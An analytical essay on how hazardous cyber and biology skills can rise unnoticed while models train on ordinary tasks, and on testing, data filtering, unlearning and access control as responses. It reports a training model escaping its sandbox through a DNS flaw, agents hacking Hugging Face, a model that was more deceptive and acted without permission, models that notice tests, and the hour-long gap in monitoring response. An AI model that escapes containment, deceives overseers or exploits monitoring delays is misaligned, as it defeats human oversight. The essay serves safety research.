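Developers' choices could also widen the gap. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary by thezvi, attributes the model's relative weakness in cyber attack and biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. If companies train their models heavily on software and deliberately keep them away from dangerous biology, scores would be uneven even if the two fields were equally easy to learn.

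Neither explanation accounts for the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed in machine-learning research, which needs no laboratory and is about as close to a coding model's training as research can get. Those failures more likely happened because no program can score the decisions that went wrong. Finding out whether an idea was worth pursuing may take months. Much of biology has the same obstacle, because researchers have to run an experiment to learn whether an idea is right.

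This suggests that, within biology, models should improve fastest where a program can check the answer against existing measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists several tests of this kind, such as predicting how a protein will function. Models should improve more slowly at choosing experiments, and most slowly at hands-on work. Mythos Preview's results fit this order fairly well, with near-expert performance on sequence data, moderate gains on the written protocol and no visible gain in planning something new.

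Nobody could synthesise every molecule that ether0 proposed, so for some tasks a predictive model replaced the experiment. During training, ether0 began to produce molecules with undesirable structures that still satisfied the checker, and Narayanan and colleagues had to filter these out and add a separate reward for quality. A model trained this way learns to produce what the checker accepts, and in biology and chemistry the checker is only as good as the measurements behind it.

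## Could a hazardous skill rise unnoticed during training on harmless tasks?

Anthropic knows that Mythos Preview improved far more at building exploits than at writing virology protocols because it tested for both. Its training scores alone would not have revealed this. The worry about unnoticed skills has four steps:

1. Training a model on one kind of task changes how well it does others.
2. The score that a developer watches during training covers only the training tasks. If those are mathematics and code, a rise in some other skill leaves no trace in the score.
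3. Developers test for hazardous skills separately, at intervals and from a fixed list.
4. A hazardous skill could therefore rise between two tests, or off the list, without anyone seeing it.

The experiments on small open models support the claim that untrained skills change, and one shows how easily such a change can go unnoticed. When Yin, Sha and colleagues trained a model to call software tools, it did better on a standard tool-calling benchmark but also became far more likely to make up tools it did not have. They noticed this only because they had written a test for it.

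Reading the training tasks would not be a reliable substitute for testing the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses whether Mythos Preview might act against its makers' wishes, describes a kind of bad behaviour that no single training example teaches. Each example looks harmless, but an unbalanced mixture can teach the model to refuse too many requests, for instance. Anthropic expects this to be harder to detect than behaviour that the training rewards directly. Skills could develop in the same way. Repairing software gives a model practice in spotting memory errors, even though a reviewer would find each repair unobjectionable.

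The argument shows only that a hazardous skill could rise unnoticed. The likelihood depends on testing, which can miss the rise if the skill has no test, or if the test is run too late or is not sensitive enough to detect the change.

### Skills that nobody tests

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company decides which hazardous skills to look for. The company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to put right. In April 2025, three areas met these conditions: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

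Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense, because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But the requirement leaves out any skill that nobody yet knows how to test. OpenAI put five such areas on a separate list for further research: working independently over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, copying itself and adapting, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks.

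At least two of the hazardous skills for which OpenAI did not yet have mature tests are close to what coding agents practise, so they are among the most likely to rise with that practice. Surge AI's training on software tasks made a model better at finishing long jobs, which is a large part of long-range autonomy. A model that learns to work around obstacles in a software project may also get better at working around a safeguard.

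The same update removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures might catch a user who runs an influence campaign, but they don't track whether each new model is more persuasive than the last. None of the five single-subject experiments on small models tested persuasion, so they offer no evidence on whether training on mathematics and code affects it.

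A short list of areas to test can be reasonable because testers have limited time, and a thorough test of the three most dangerous areas is probably more useful than a quick look at thirty. A company can add areas later, but it will have no earlier measurements of them for comparison.

### Two checkpoints of one model

The best public evidence of a hazardous skill changing between tests comes from AISI's external testing of two Mythos Preview checkpoints. The first checkpoint completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

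| Test | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on the company network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Complete attacks on the industrial network | None | 3 of 10 | None |
| Epoch AI's security index | Very close to GPT-5.5 | About 7 months ahead of trend | About 3 months ahead of trend |

Epoch AI identifies the newer checkpoint as the version that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's first published results were for a weaker model than the one the partners were already using. Epoch AI thinks this also explains part of the public argument over Mythos Preview. Sceptics claimed that the model was no better at security than GPT-5.5, which was roughly true of the early checkpoint.

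AISI made few attempts, so luck could explain some of the difference. If the two checkpoints were equally good at attacking the company network, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would still appear in about 37% of comparisons. For the industrial network, assuming ten attempts by each checkpoint, the figure is about 21%. Neither result is convincing alone, but both point the same way, as does Epoch AI's index, which also draws on other benchmarks.

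Small gains in reliability compound over the steps of a long attack, so a hazardous skill can rise without a dramatic shift in the model. A few weeks of training that makes a model slightly more careful could turn a rare success into a common one, and a developer that tested only at the start of those weeks would miss the change.

Anthropic has not published what it did between the two checkpoints. It may have continued with ordinary reinforcement learning, added security tasks or changed something else. Its statement that it did not explicitly train the model for these capabilities does not rule out any of these. The comparison is good evidence that a hazardous skill can rise late in a model's development, but much weaker evidence that harmless tasks caused the rise.

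### Tests with too little room

A test that is too easy can also miss a rise in skill. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks first used to compare them. According to Epoch AI, the gap between them became visible only when researchers released harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI could find no public benchmark for vulnerability discovery on which the best models weren't already near the maximum. Everyone was already testing security skills, so the problem was the difficulty of the tests.

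AISI has the same problem with its shorter security tasks. It uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes 80% of the time. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI can still calculate a time horizon only because it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, and it says this limit leads it to underestimate what the models can do. It allows 100 million tokens on its network simulations.

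Testing every checkpoint under the same tight token limit lets a developer compare them fairly, but it may underestimate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do with any of them.

Ceilings on biology tests can also hide differences between snapshots of the same model. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview, including versions without safety training, and reported the highest score, which is a sensible way to avoid understating a hazard. Its trials with human experts take much longer, so it ran those on a single earlier snapshot, and justified this by noting that the earlier snapshot and the released model had comparable scores on the automated tests. But the model was already close to the top of some of those tests, where two snapshots will get similar scores even if one has become noticeably better.

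Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now suggests that developers track how often this happens and set a level at which they stop.

### How many attempts does a test need?

Even a well-designed test can miss a rise if the model makes too few attempts. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 5.8% on an attack would still fail 50 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.942^50). By the usual 95% standard, 50 straight failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 6%.

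The table extends this to other numbers of attempts. The last column gives the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 20 attempts if the model's true success rate were the highest consistent with the test result.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 140 | 2.1% | 35% |
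| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

Ten failures give almost no reassurance about an attack that someone can easily repeat, because the true success rate could still be a few percent. Such a rate matters less for a laboratory procedure that takes months.

Detecting a change between two checkpoints takes more attempts. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real difference. These two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. To distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 15%, the number of attempts at each checkpoint is then about:

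(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

A more careful version of the formula gives about 140 attempts. Distinguishing 5% from 10% takes more than 400, mainly because the formula divides by the square of the gap, and this gap is half as large. Distinguishing 30% from 60%, as AISI would have needed to do with its two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, takes about 40 attempts, and AISI made 10.

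Tracking many skills during training would take a lot of compute. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, testing one skill at one checkpoint with 140 attempts could use 14 billion tokens. A developer that wanted to track 20 skills over 10 checkpoints would need 200 such tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about ten tests would show a change even if no skill had changed, so the developer would need a stricter standard and therefore more attempts per test.

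Short tasks take far fewer resources to repeat. They can provide a warning if the skills they measure are components of the longer attack, but they can't show whether the model can combine those skills. Repeating one task many times measures performance only on that task. A model might fail on one simulated network 140 times because of a quirk in the network's design and do well on the next.

### What developers have caught, and what they nearly missed

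So far, developers have caught the best-known rises before general release. Anthropic was already testing security skills when it trained Mythos Preview. It saw the jump in its own tests and gave the model only to selected partners. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra, the company concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

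Tests before release have also caught changes in behaviour. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI presumably wanted neither change, so this is evidence that training can change behaviour in ways its designers did not intend.

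The argument for unnoticed rises would be much stronger if a developer had discovered a new hazardous skill only after it caused harm. Two episodes at OpenAI come close, but in both the company seems to have been surprised by its agents' behaviour rather than by a new skill. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company gave to a limited number of its staff. They ran into failures that none of its pre-deployment tests had covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on what it had seen, and restored access for a limited group. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, but the company was already tracking cybersecurity as a hazardous skill.

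Anthropic says in its system card for Mythos Preview that it found oversights late in its evaluation process that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. It also says its judgements depend more and more on opinion, because the model has reached the top of many tests that produce a clear score.

Public cases are a biased sample, because developers can report only the rises they noticed. But if a model with millions of users had a strong undetected hacking skill, it would probably attract people who put it to use, and the developer might soon find out. A skill that few users would try, such as planning the release of a virus, could remain hidden for longer.

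### Could one general score stand in for the missing tests?

A developer that can't test every hazardous skill at every checkpoint might track a single measure of general ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assume that hazardous skills rise with it. This index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mythos Preview's lead over the trend was similar on Anthropic's version of the index and on Epoch AI's security index, so a general score would have been a fair guide to overall security skill.

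A model's general score is a much poorer guide to small differences between two checkpoints than to large differences between models. Suppose, for illustration, that general and security scores have a correlation of 0.95 across many models, and that security scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The general score then predicts a model's security score with a typical error of 10 × √(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.1 points. That is accurate enough to tell a 2023 model from a 2026 one. But if two checkpoints a few weeks apart differ by only two points, the error is larger than the change the developer wants to detect.

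Models with similar general skill can also differ in hazardous skill. Xiaomi's two new models have similar coding scores, but the larger one builds complete exploits three times as often. A developer that judged risk by coding scores would have rated the two as nearly equal risks.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that the industry agree limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, along with other tests.

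Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next. If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 0.25, and the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if the model had given equal probability to four possible words each time.

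This could work well for pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, but it fits reinforcement learning badly. Practice on problems with checkable answers makes a model better at solving them without teaching it to predict ordinary text. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

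Perplexity might still give a rough idea of how much a hazardous skill could rise in later training, though not of how much it has risen. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, a model that predicts text very well may have more for that training to bring out.

Developers already use general ability as a warning sign. Anthropic says that early signs during the training of Mythos Preview suggested very strong general abilities. The company was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. Since August, OpenAI has required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools when the model is at least as capable as its Sol models. A general score is much better suited to giving this kind of warning, because it only has to show when the slower and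 more expensive tests are worth running.

### What the rules require, and when

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, compares company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies typically call for evaluation before deployment, during training and after deployment, though the details vary a good deal.

| Rules | What they cover | When they apply |
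|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Whether models have crossed its thresholds, and the overall risk | Regular risk reports, plus a new discussion when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before deployment at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level |
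| EU rules, as OpenAI applies them | OpenAI's most capable models | A reassessment at least every six months, and a revision if a model's capabilities change |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines (September 2026) | Reinforcement learning runs | Before a frontier run begins or continues |

Anthropic does more than its written policy requires, at least as its system card describes the policy. The duty to publish a new discussion begins with a release, but the company says that it generally tests several snapshots and that its risk assessments also inform decisions about whether to continue training. The card's policy-related tests cover chemical and biological weapons and the risks of autonomous models, while security has a separate section. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release as a matter of judgement, since it states that the policy did not require this.

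OpenAI's framework sets a duty during development for models at the Critical level, but a developer has to test a model during development to discover that it is Critical. OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion about Astra in August, when the model already existed, and only then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The earlier part of the training went ahead without that requirement.

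The EU places legal obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under the EU rules, to consider at least every six months whether to update its published reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a model's report if later training changes what the model can do.

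In February, AISI estimated that the length of security task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about 2.4-fold in six months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have both since exceeded that trend. The duty to revise a report after a change in capability should cover the six-month gap, but only if the developer has measured the change.

A model that the company uses only internally may also fall outside these reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with the EU and Californian rules, applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models. It covers internal use in only some cases, where the danger is that a model might evade human oversight.

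OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues for an earlier check, in which developers would have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI developers will have trouble making their cases as rigorous as those industries do.

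卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines also require a member of another team to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert within the set time, training pauses automatically.

The guidelines would leave some gaps in testing. They rely on containment, live monitoring and training that discourages bad behaviour, and The Indian Express notes that they do not cover internal or external deployment. Both press accounts focus on what a model might do during the run, and neither describes regular tests for new biological or persuasive skills. Hacking is a partial exception, because OpenAI suggests having checkpoints from the run attack the sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models work) to find weaknesses, which would also test how well those checkpoints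 can break out.

### Why a test at release can be too late

An agent can do harm during training because each attempt at a coding or office task involves running commands on real computers, and a long run includes a great many attempts. If the model has learned to break out of its environment, it can do so long before anybody considers releasing it. Testing at release suited chatbots, which could do little harm until somebody talked to them.

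OpenAI had such an incident on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a research model in training exploited a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and got limited internet access. The agent used this access to query a public chatbot, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

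OpenAI had been treating its models' hacking ability as a serious risk for weeks and had already rebuilt much of its research environment, so the skill did not rise unnoticed in this case. The agent still found a gap during a training task, and no test at release could have prevented that.

Since the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI has been changing where its models train and how it monitors them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release.

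Under the rules that OpenAI described in August, automated detectors read every token that a monitored model produces, and the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to stop the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after its suspicious activity is spotted. IT之家 reports that a newer control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the delay now comes from deciding whether to give the order. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth of the computing power needed to run the models being watched.

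Monitoring during training can only detect skills that the model uses. A model could become much better at planning a biological attack while practising software repairs, and monitoring would miss this because no software task requires that skill. The danger from such a skill begins when someone with bad intentions gets access to the model, so thorough testing before anyone outside a small group can use it may be early enough.

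That moment often comes before public release. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. According to the *Alignment Risk Update*, employees now use the model for research, model training and security, in some cases with little human involvement.

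## Can a developer improve coding and reasoning without the hazardous skills?

If testing can miss a rise in a hazardous skill, a developer might prefer to prevent the rise. Leaving hazardous tasks out of reinforcement learning does little if the model learns the skill from harmless tasks. How much it learns from harmless tasks probably depends on the field.

Exploit development shares most of its steps with debugging, so a developer who wants a model to repair memory errors in a large program has to teach it much of what an attacker does. Weapons biology depends more on specific facts, such as the properties of certain pathogens and the details of laboratory procedures, which repairing software doesn't teach. If the reweighting account is correct and reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model learned earlier, it shouldn't teach the model facts it never read.

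In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line between knowledge and tendencies. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can find and delete those documents. A tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, and deleting rude text does not reliably prevent it. Debugging skill is also hard to remove, because nearly all code teaches it.

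Chemistry and cybersecurity have some similarities, though. The chemistry model ether0 learned to design molecules mostly through practice. The last steps of an exploit require specialised knowledge of software defences, and a developer might be able to withhold that knowledge.

### Filtering what the model reads

Filtering means deleting text about a hazardous subject before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to extract key terms from documents on hazardous biology, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. In the strict version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main pretraining set. In a milder version, they used a small classifier in the final stage of pretraining to restore flagged documents that were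 harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They saw no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

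Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text also did not improve their scores on hazardous biology, but the same fine-tuning quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after pretraining. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as the best safeguards added after pretraining. These results fit the reweighting account, although fine-tuning on Wikipedia text is a much gentler test than a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

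Filtering can't stop a model from using information it finds later. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an agent with a search tool could look up some of what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could also find the passage, which limits how much help the model adds. That is only partly reassuring, because the specialists who tested Mythos Preview valued it for compressing weeks of reading into one session.

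Filtering training data can also weaken skills related to the one being removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical skill from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping biology. For the same loss of medical skill, deleting only the medical words and phrases did less damage to biology than deleting whole documents, because a document that mentions a drug once may be mostly about something else.

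It also removed more medical ability as the models grew. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects, including biology.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a filtered skill returns as models improve generally. It compares models that predict protein sequences, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by how well the altered protein would work. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins and 36% as much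 on viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%). So roughly a third of the improvement on viral proteins came from training on other proteins.

Retroviruses accounted for most of the loss, and performance on some other virus families barely fell. Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance at modest cost, so Maiwald and colleagues consider filtering moderately effective but not durable against someone who has the relevant data. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, whereas outsiders can't retrain a model with private weights unless the company cooperates.

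None of these three studies filtered out computer security material. A developer could delete descriptions of exploits, but models ordinarily learn to program from bug reports and patches, which also show what memory errors look like. Filtering might therefore weaken a model's skill at the later stages of exploit development but leave its ability to find vulnerabilities largely intact. Xiaomi's two models code about equally well but differ in exploit skill, which offers some indirect support for this.

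### Removing knowledge after training

Researchers call the removal of knowledge from a finished model *unlearning*. Most methods train the model on two goals at once:

Total loss = forget loss + γ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material, and the retain loss rises if it gets worse at everything else. The number γ sets the weight on the retain loss. In gradient ascent, a crude method, the forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign flipped, so minimizing it makes the unwanted text less probable. Another method trains the model to turn the unwanted text into random internal activity.

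*Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) reports results for gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Guessing scores 25% on these four-option tests, so the last column shows how much of its score above 25% the model lost.

| Test | Before | After | Loss of score above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64.7 | 26.8 | 95% |
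| Hazardous computer security | 44.5 | 33.0 | 59% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5 | 40.8 | 53% |

The method removed nearly all of the measured biology knowledge, but also about half of the model's general knowledge. The security score fell by about the same proportion as general knowledge, which suggests that little of that loss was specific to security. Better methods do less unintended damage, but *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that harmful and legitimate requests in the same field share vocabulary and much of the model's early processing, and diverge mostly in its deeper layers. Changing the shared part therefore impairs the model's handling of both kinds of request.

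Removed knowledge can also come back. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes using two standard methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuning the model on school mathematics problems. The hazardous knowledge returned as the model's mathematics improved. It also returned when the model was fine-tuned on news articles. The method that initially removed more of the knowledge lost its effect faster.

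One likely reason is that removal often hides knowledge without erasing it. *Deep Ignorance* quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Later training can disturb the wrapper, even when that training is on an unrelated subject.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the topic of later training is a poor guide to whether a model regains knowledge it was made to forget. The researchers taught a model facts about 200 invented authors, then made it forget ten of the authors. Further training on other facts about those ten restored much less of the forgotten material than training on questions about different authors that were worded like the forgotten questions. A developer who judges by topic alone could therefore easily miss which harmless data set will undo a removal. Rephrasing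 the material in many ways before removing it made the removal faster and more durable.

Developers may be able to prevent removed knowledge from returning. Wang and colleagues made removal 23% more robust, on average across six later tasks, by adding a penalty that favours weights that later training on a harmless task would barely change. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed by a newer method did not return after harmless training, in models with about 3 billion parameters.

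All of these experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show what RLVR would do. RLVR may restore less of the removed knowledge, because it usually changes a model less than imitation does. A developer can also avoid the problem by removing the knowledge after reinforcement learning and repeating the removal after any further training. But the tests mostly measure recall of facts. No result here shows that unlearning can remove a skill like exploit development, which a model builds from abilities it needs for other work.

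### Holding a skill down while others grow

In April 2026, Anthropic said it had tried to hold back a commercial model's cyber skills while improving its other skills. It released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and said Opus 4.7's cyber skills were less advanced than Mythos Preview's. During training, it said, it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The announcement doesn't describe the method or how well it worked.

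Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks, and that it devises ways to check its own work before reporting back. Such checking helps a model repair software, and would also help it find out whether an exploit works.

Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview at security, but this does not show that Anthropic's effort to reduce that skill succeeded, because Opus 4.7 was also less capable in general. It scored about one point above the earlier trend on Anthropic's index of general ability, while Mythos Preview was much further above it. To show an effect, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without that effort, or at least show that its security scores were lower than its general ability would predict.

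Later scores are also inconclusive. Opus 4.8 was well behind Mythos Preview at carrying out complete attacks, but the later Opus 5.5 was not far behind Mythos 5.2 at rediscovering known flaws. It is unclear whether Anthropic continued the attempt after Opus 4.7.

In the strategy theory that Cheng and colleagues proposed, a change on one problem spreads to others according to their overlap, which makes it difficult to hold a skill down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cuts a strategy's weight on security tasks to a tenth. If debugging has an overlap of 0.8 with those tasks, the strategy's weight in debugging falls to 0.1^0.8, or about 16% of its original value. In algebra, with an overlap of 0.1, it falls only to about 79%. Rewarding the strategy in debugging would then raise its weight in security again. The developer can separate debugging from security skills only to the extent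 that the model represents them differently.

A low security score might also mean that the model has stopped using a skill it still has, and later training might bring that skill back, much as training on school mathematics brought back hazardous biology. A developer who suppresses a skill should therefore check that it stays suppressed when testers try hard to elicit it, and check again after each further round of training.

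### Keeping the skill and limiting its use

A developer can also accept that the model has the skill and control who can use it. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse), or give the full model only to people it has vetted.

Anthropic combined these methods in April. It limited Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing. It released Opus 4.7 to everyone, with safeguards that automatically block prohibited or high-risk security requests, and invited security professionals with legitimate uses to apply to its Cyber Verification Program. Trying the safeguards on a weaker model would show Anthropic how they work in practice before it gave wider access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. OpenAI has likewise limited access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber features.

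This approach reduces the model's general ability only slightly, and it doesn't require separating debugging from exploit development inside the network. But the developer must still tell good requests from bad ones, and a request to find the flaws in a program may look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Vetting users helps, but a small charity or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may struggle to get approval, while a large company gets it quickly.

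The restrictions also depend on the developer keeping control of the model, so they can't protect a model whose weights are public. They apply to users, so they would not have stopped an agent from escaping its environment during training. Training on mathematics can also weaken refusals, as it did in Qwen, so a developer has to restore and retest them after reinforcement learning.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining restricted access with removal. The network has a large shared core and a small module for each restricted subject. The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised private code. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only about half the time. Much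 of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can switch off for ordinary users and on for a vetted laboratory.

Turning four modules on or off gives 16 versions of a model from a single training run, while filtering needs a separate run for each version. With a module off, the model predicted text on that module's subject about as poorly as a model that had never trained on it. The modules did better than filtering when only half of the training text carried a subject label, as might happen with a real data set. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a related method on a model trained on Wikipedia and also found that the method removed biology knowledge with less damage to other subjects than deleting articles did.

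Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted text, but didn't check whether they could carry out tasks. They trained the cybersecurity module on research papers and the core on a large collection of ordinary code. Switching off the module could therefore make the model worse at predicting security literature without making it much worse at finding bugs. Roland and colleagues warn that when a restricted skill overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. They also don't know whether later training would strengthen or erode the separation.

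### If better attack means better defence

Anthropic's case for accepting a model's hacking skill is that defenders need it too. Carlini and colleagues argue that the general improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also made it better at patching them. A developer that suppressed the skill would withhold it from the people who repair software, while attackers could use another company's model, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

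Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did. Fuzzers are now a standard part of defence, and the OSS-Fuzz project runs them continuously on important open-source software. The researchers expect language models to follow the same course because, in their view, defenders will eventually be able to find and fix flaws before releasing new code.

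The comparison with fuzzers is reasonable for vulnerability discovery but weaker for exploit development. A fuzzer produces a crash, and someone with rare skills still has to turn it into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview can do that work itself. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for a serious flaw in the evening and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Attack and defence also don't improve at the same rate, since the biggest gain between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was in exploits. Anthropic sells these models, so it benefits if people accept the comparison.

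The greater worry is the time before defenders catch up, which Carlini and colleagues themselves expect may be "tumultuous". A model can find flaws much faster than people can fix them. Anthropic has professional reviewers check the most severe findings before reporting them, to avoid overwhelming volunteer maintainers. It then allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. By AISI's February estimate, the length of security task that the best models can complete nearly doubles in that time. A fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was.

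Limited release is meant to give defenders a head start on securing the most important systems. How much it helps depends on how many flaws they fix before similar skills become widely available. Nearly all the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the model. Defenders outside the programme get little direct benefit in the meantime.

The argument works much less well for biology. Roland and colleagues point out that knowledge of how to make vaccines overlaps with knowledge of how to make weapons, so removing the dangerous knowledge would also remove some that is useful. But a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, whereas a vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before it reaches anyone. A developer therefore has a stronger reason to withhold dangerous biology than dangerous cyber skills. It also gives up less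 by doing so, because coding practice depends much less on virology than on the study of software bugs.
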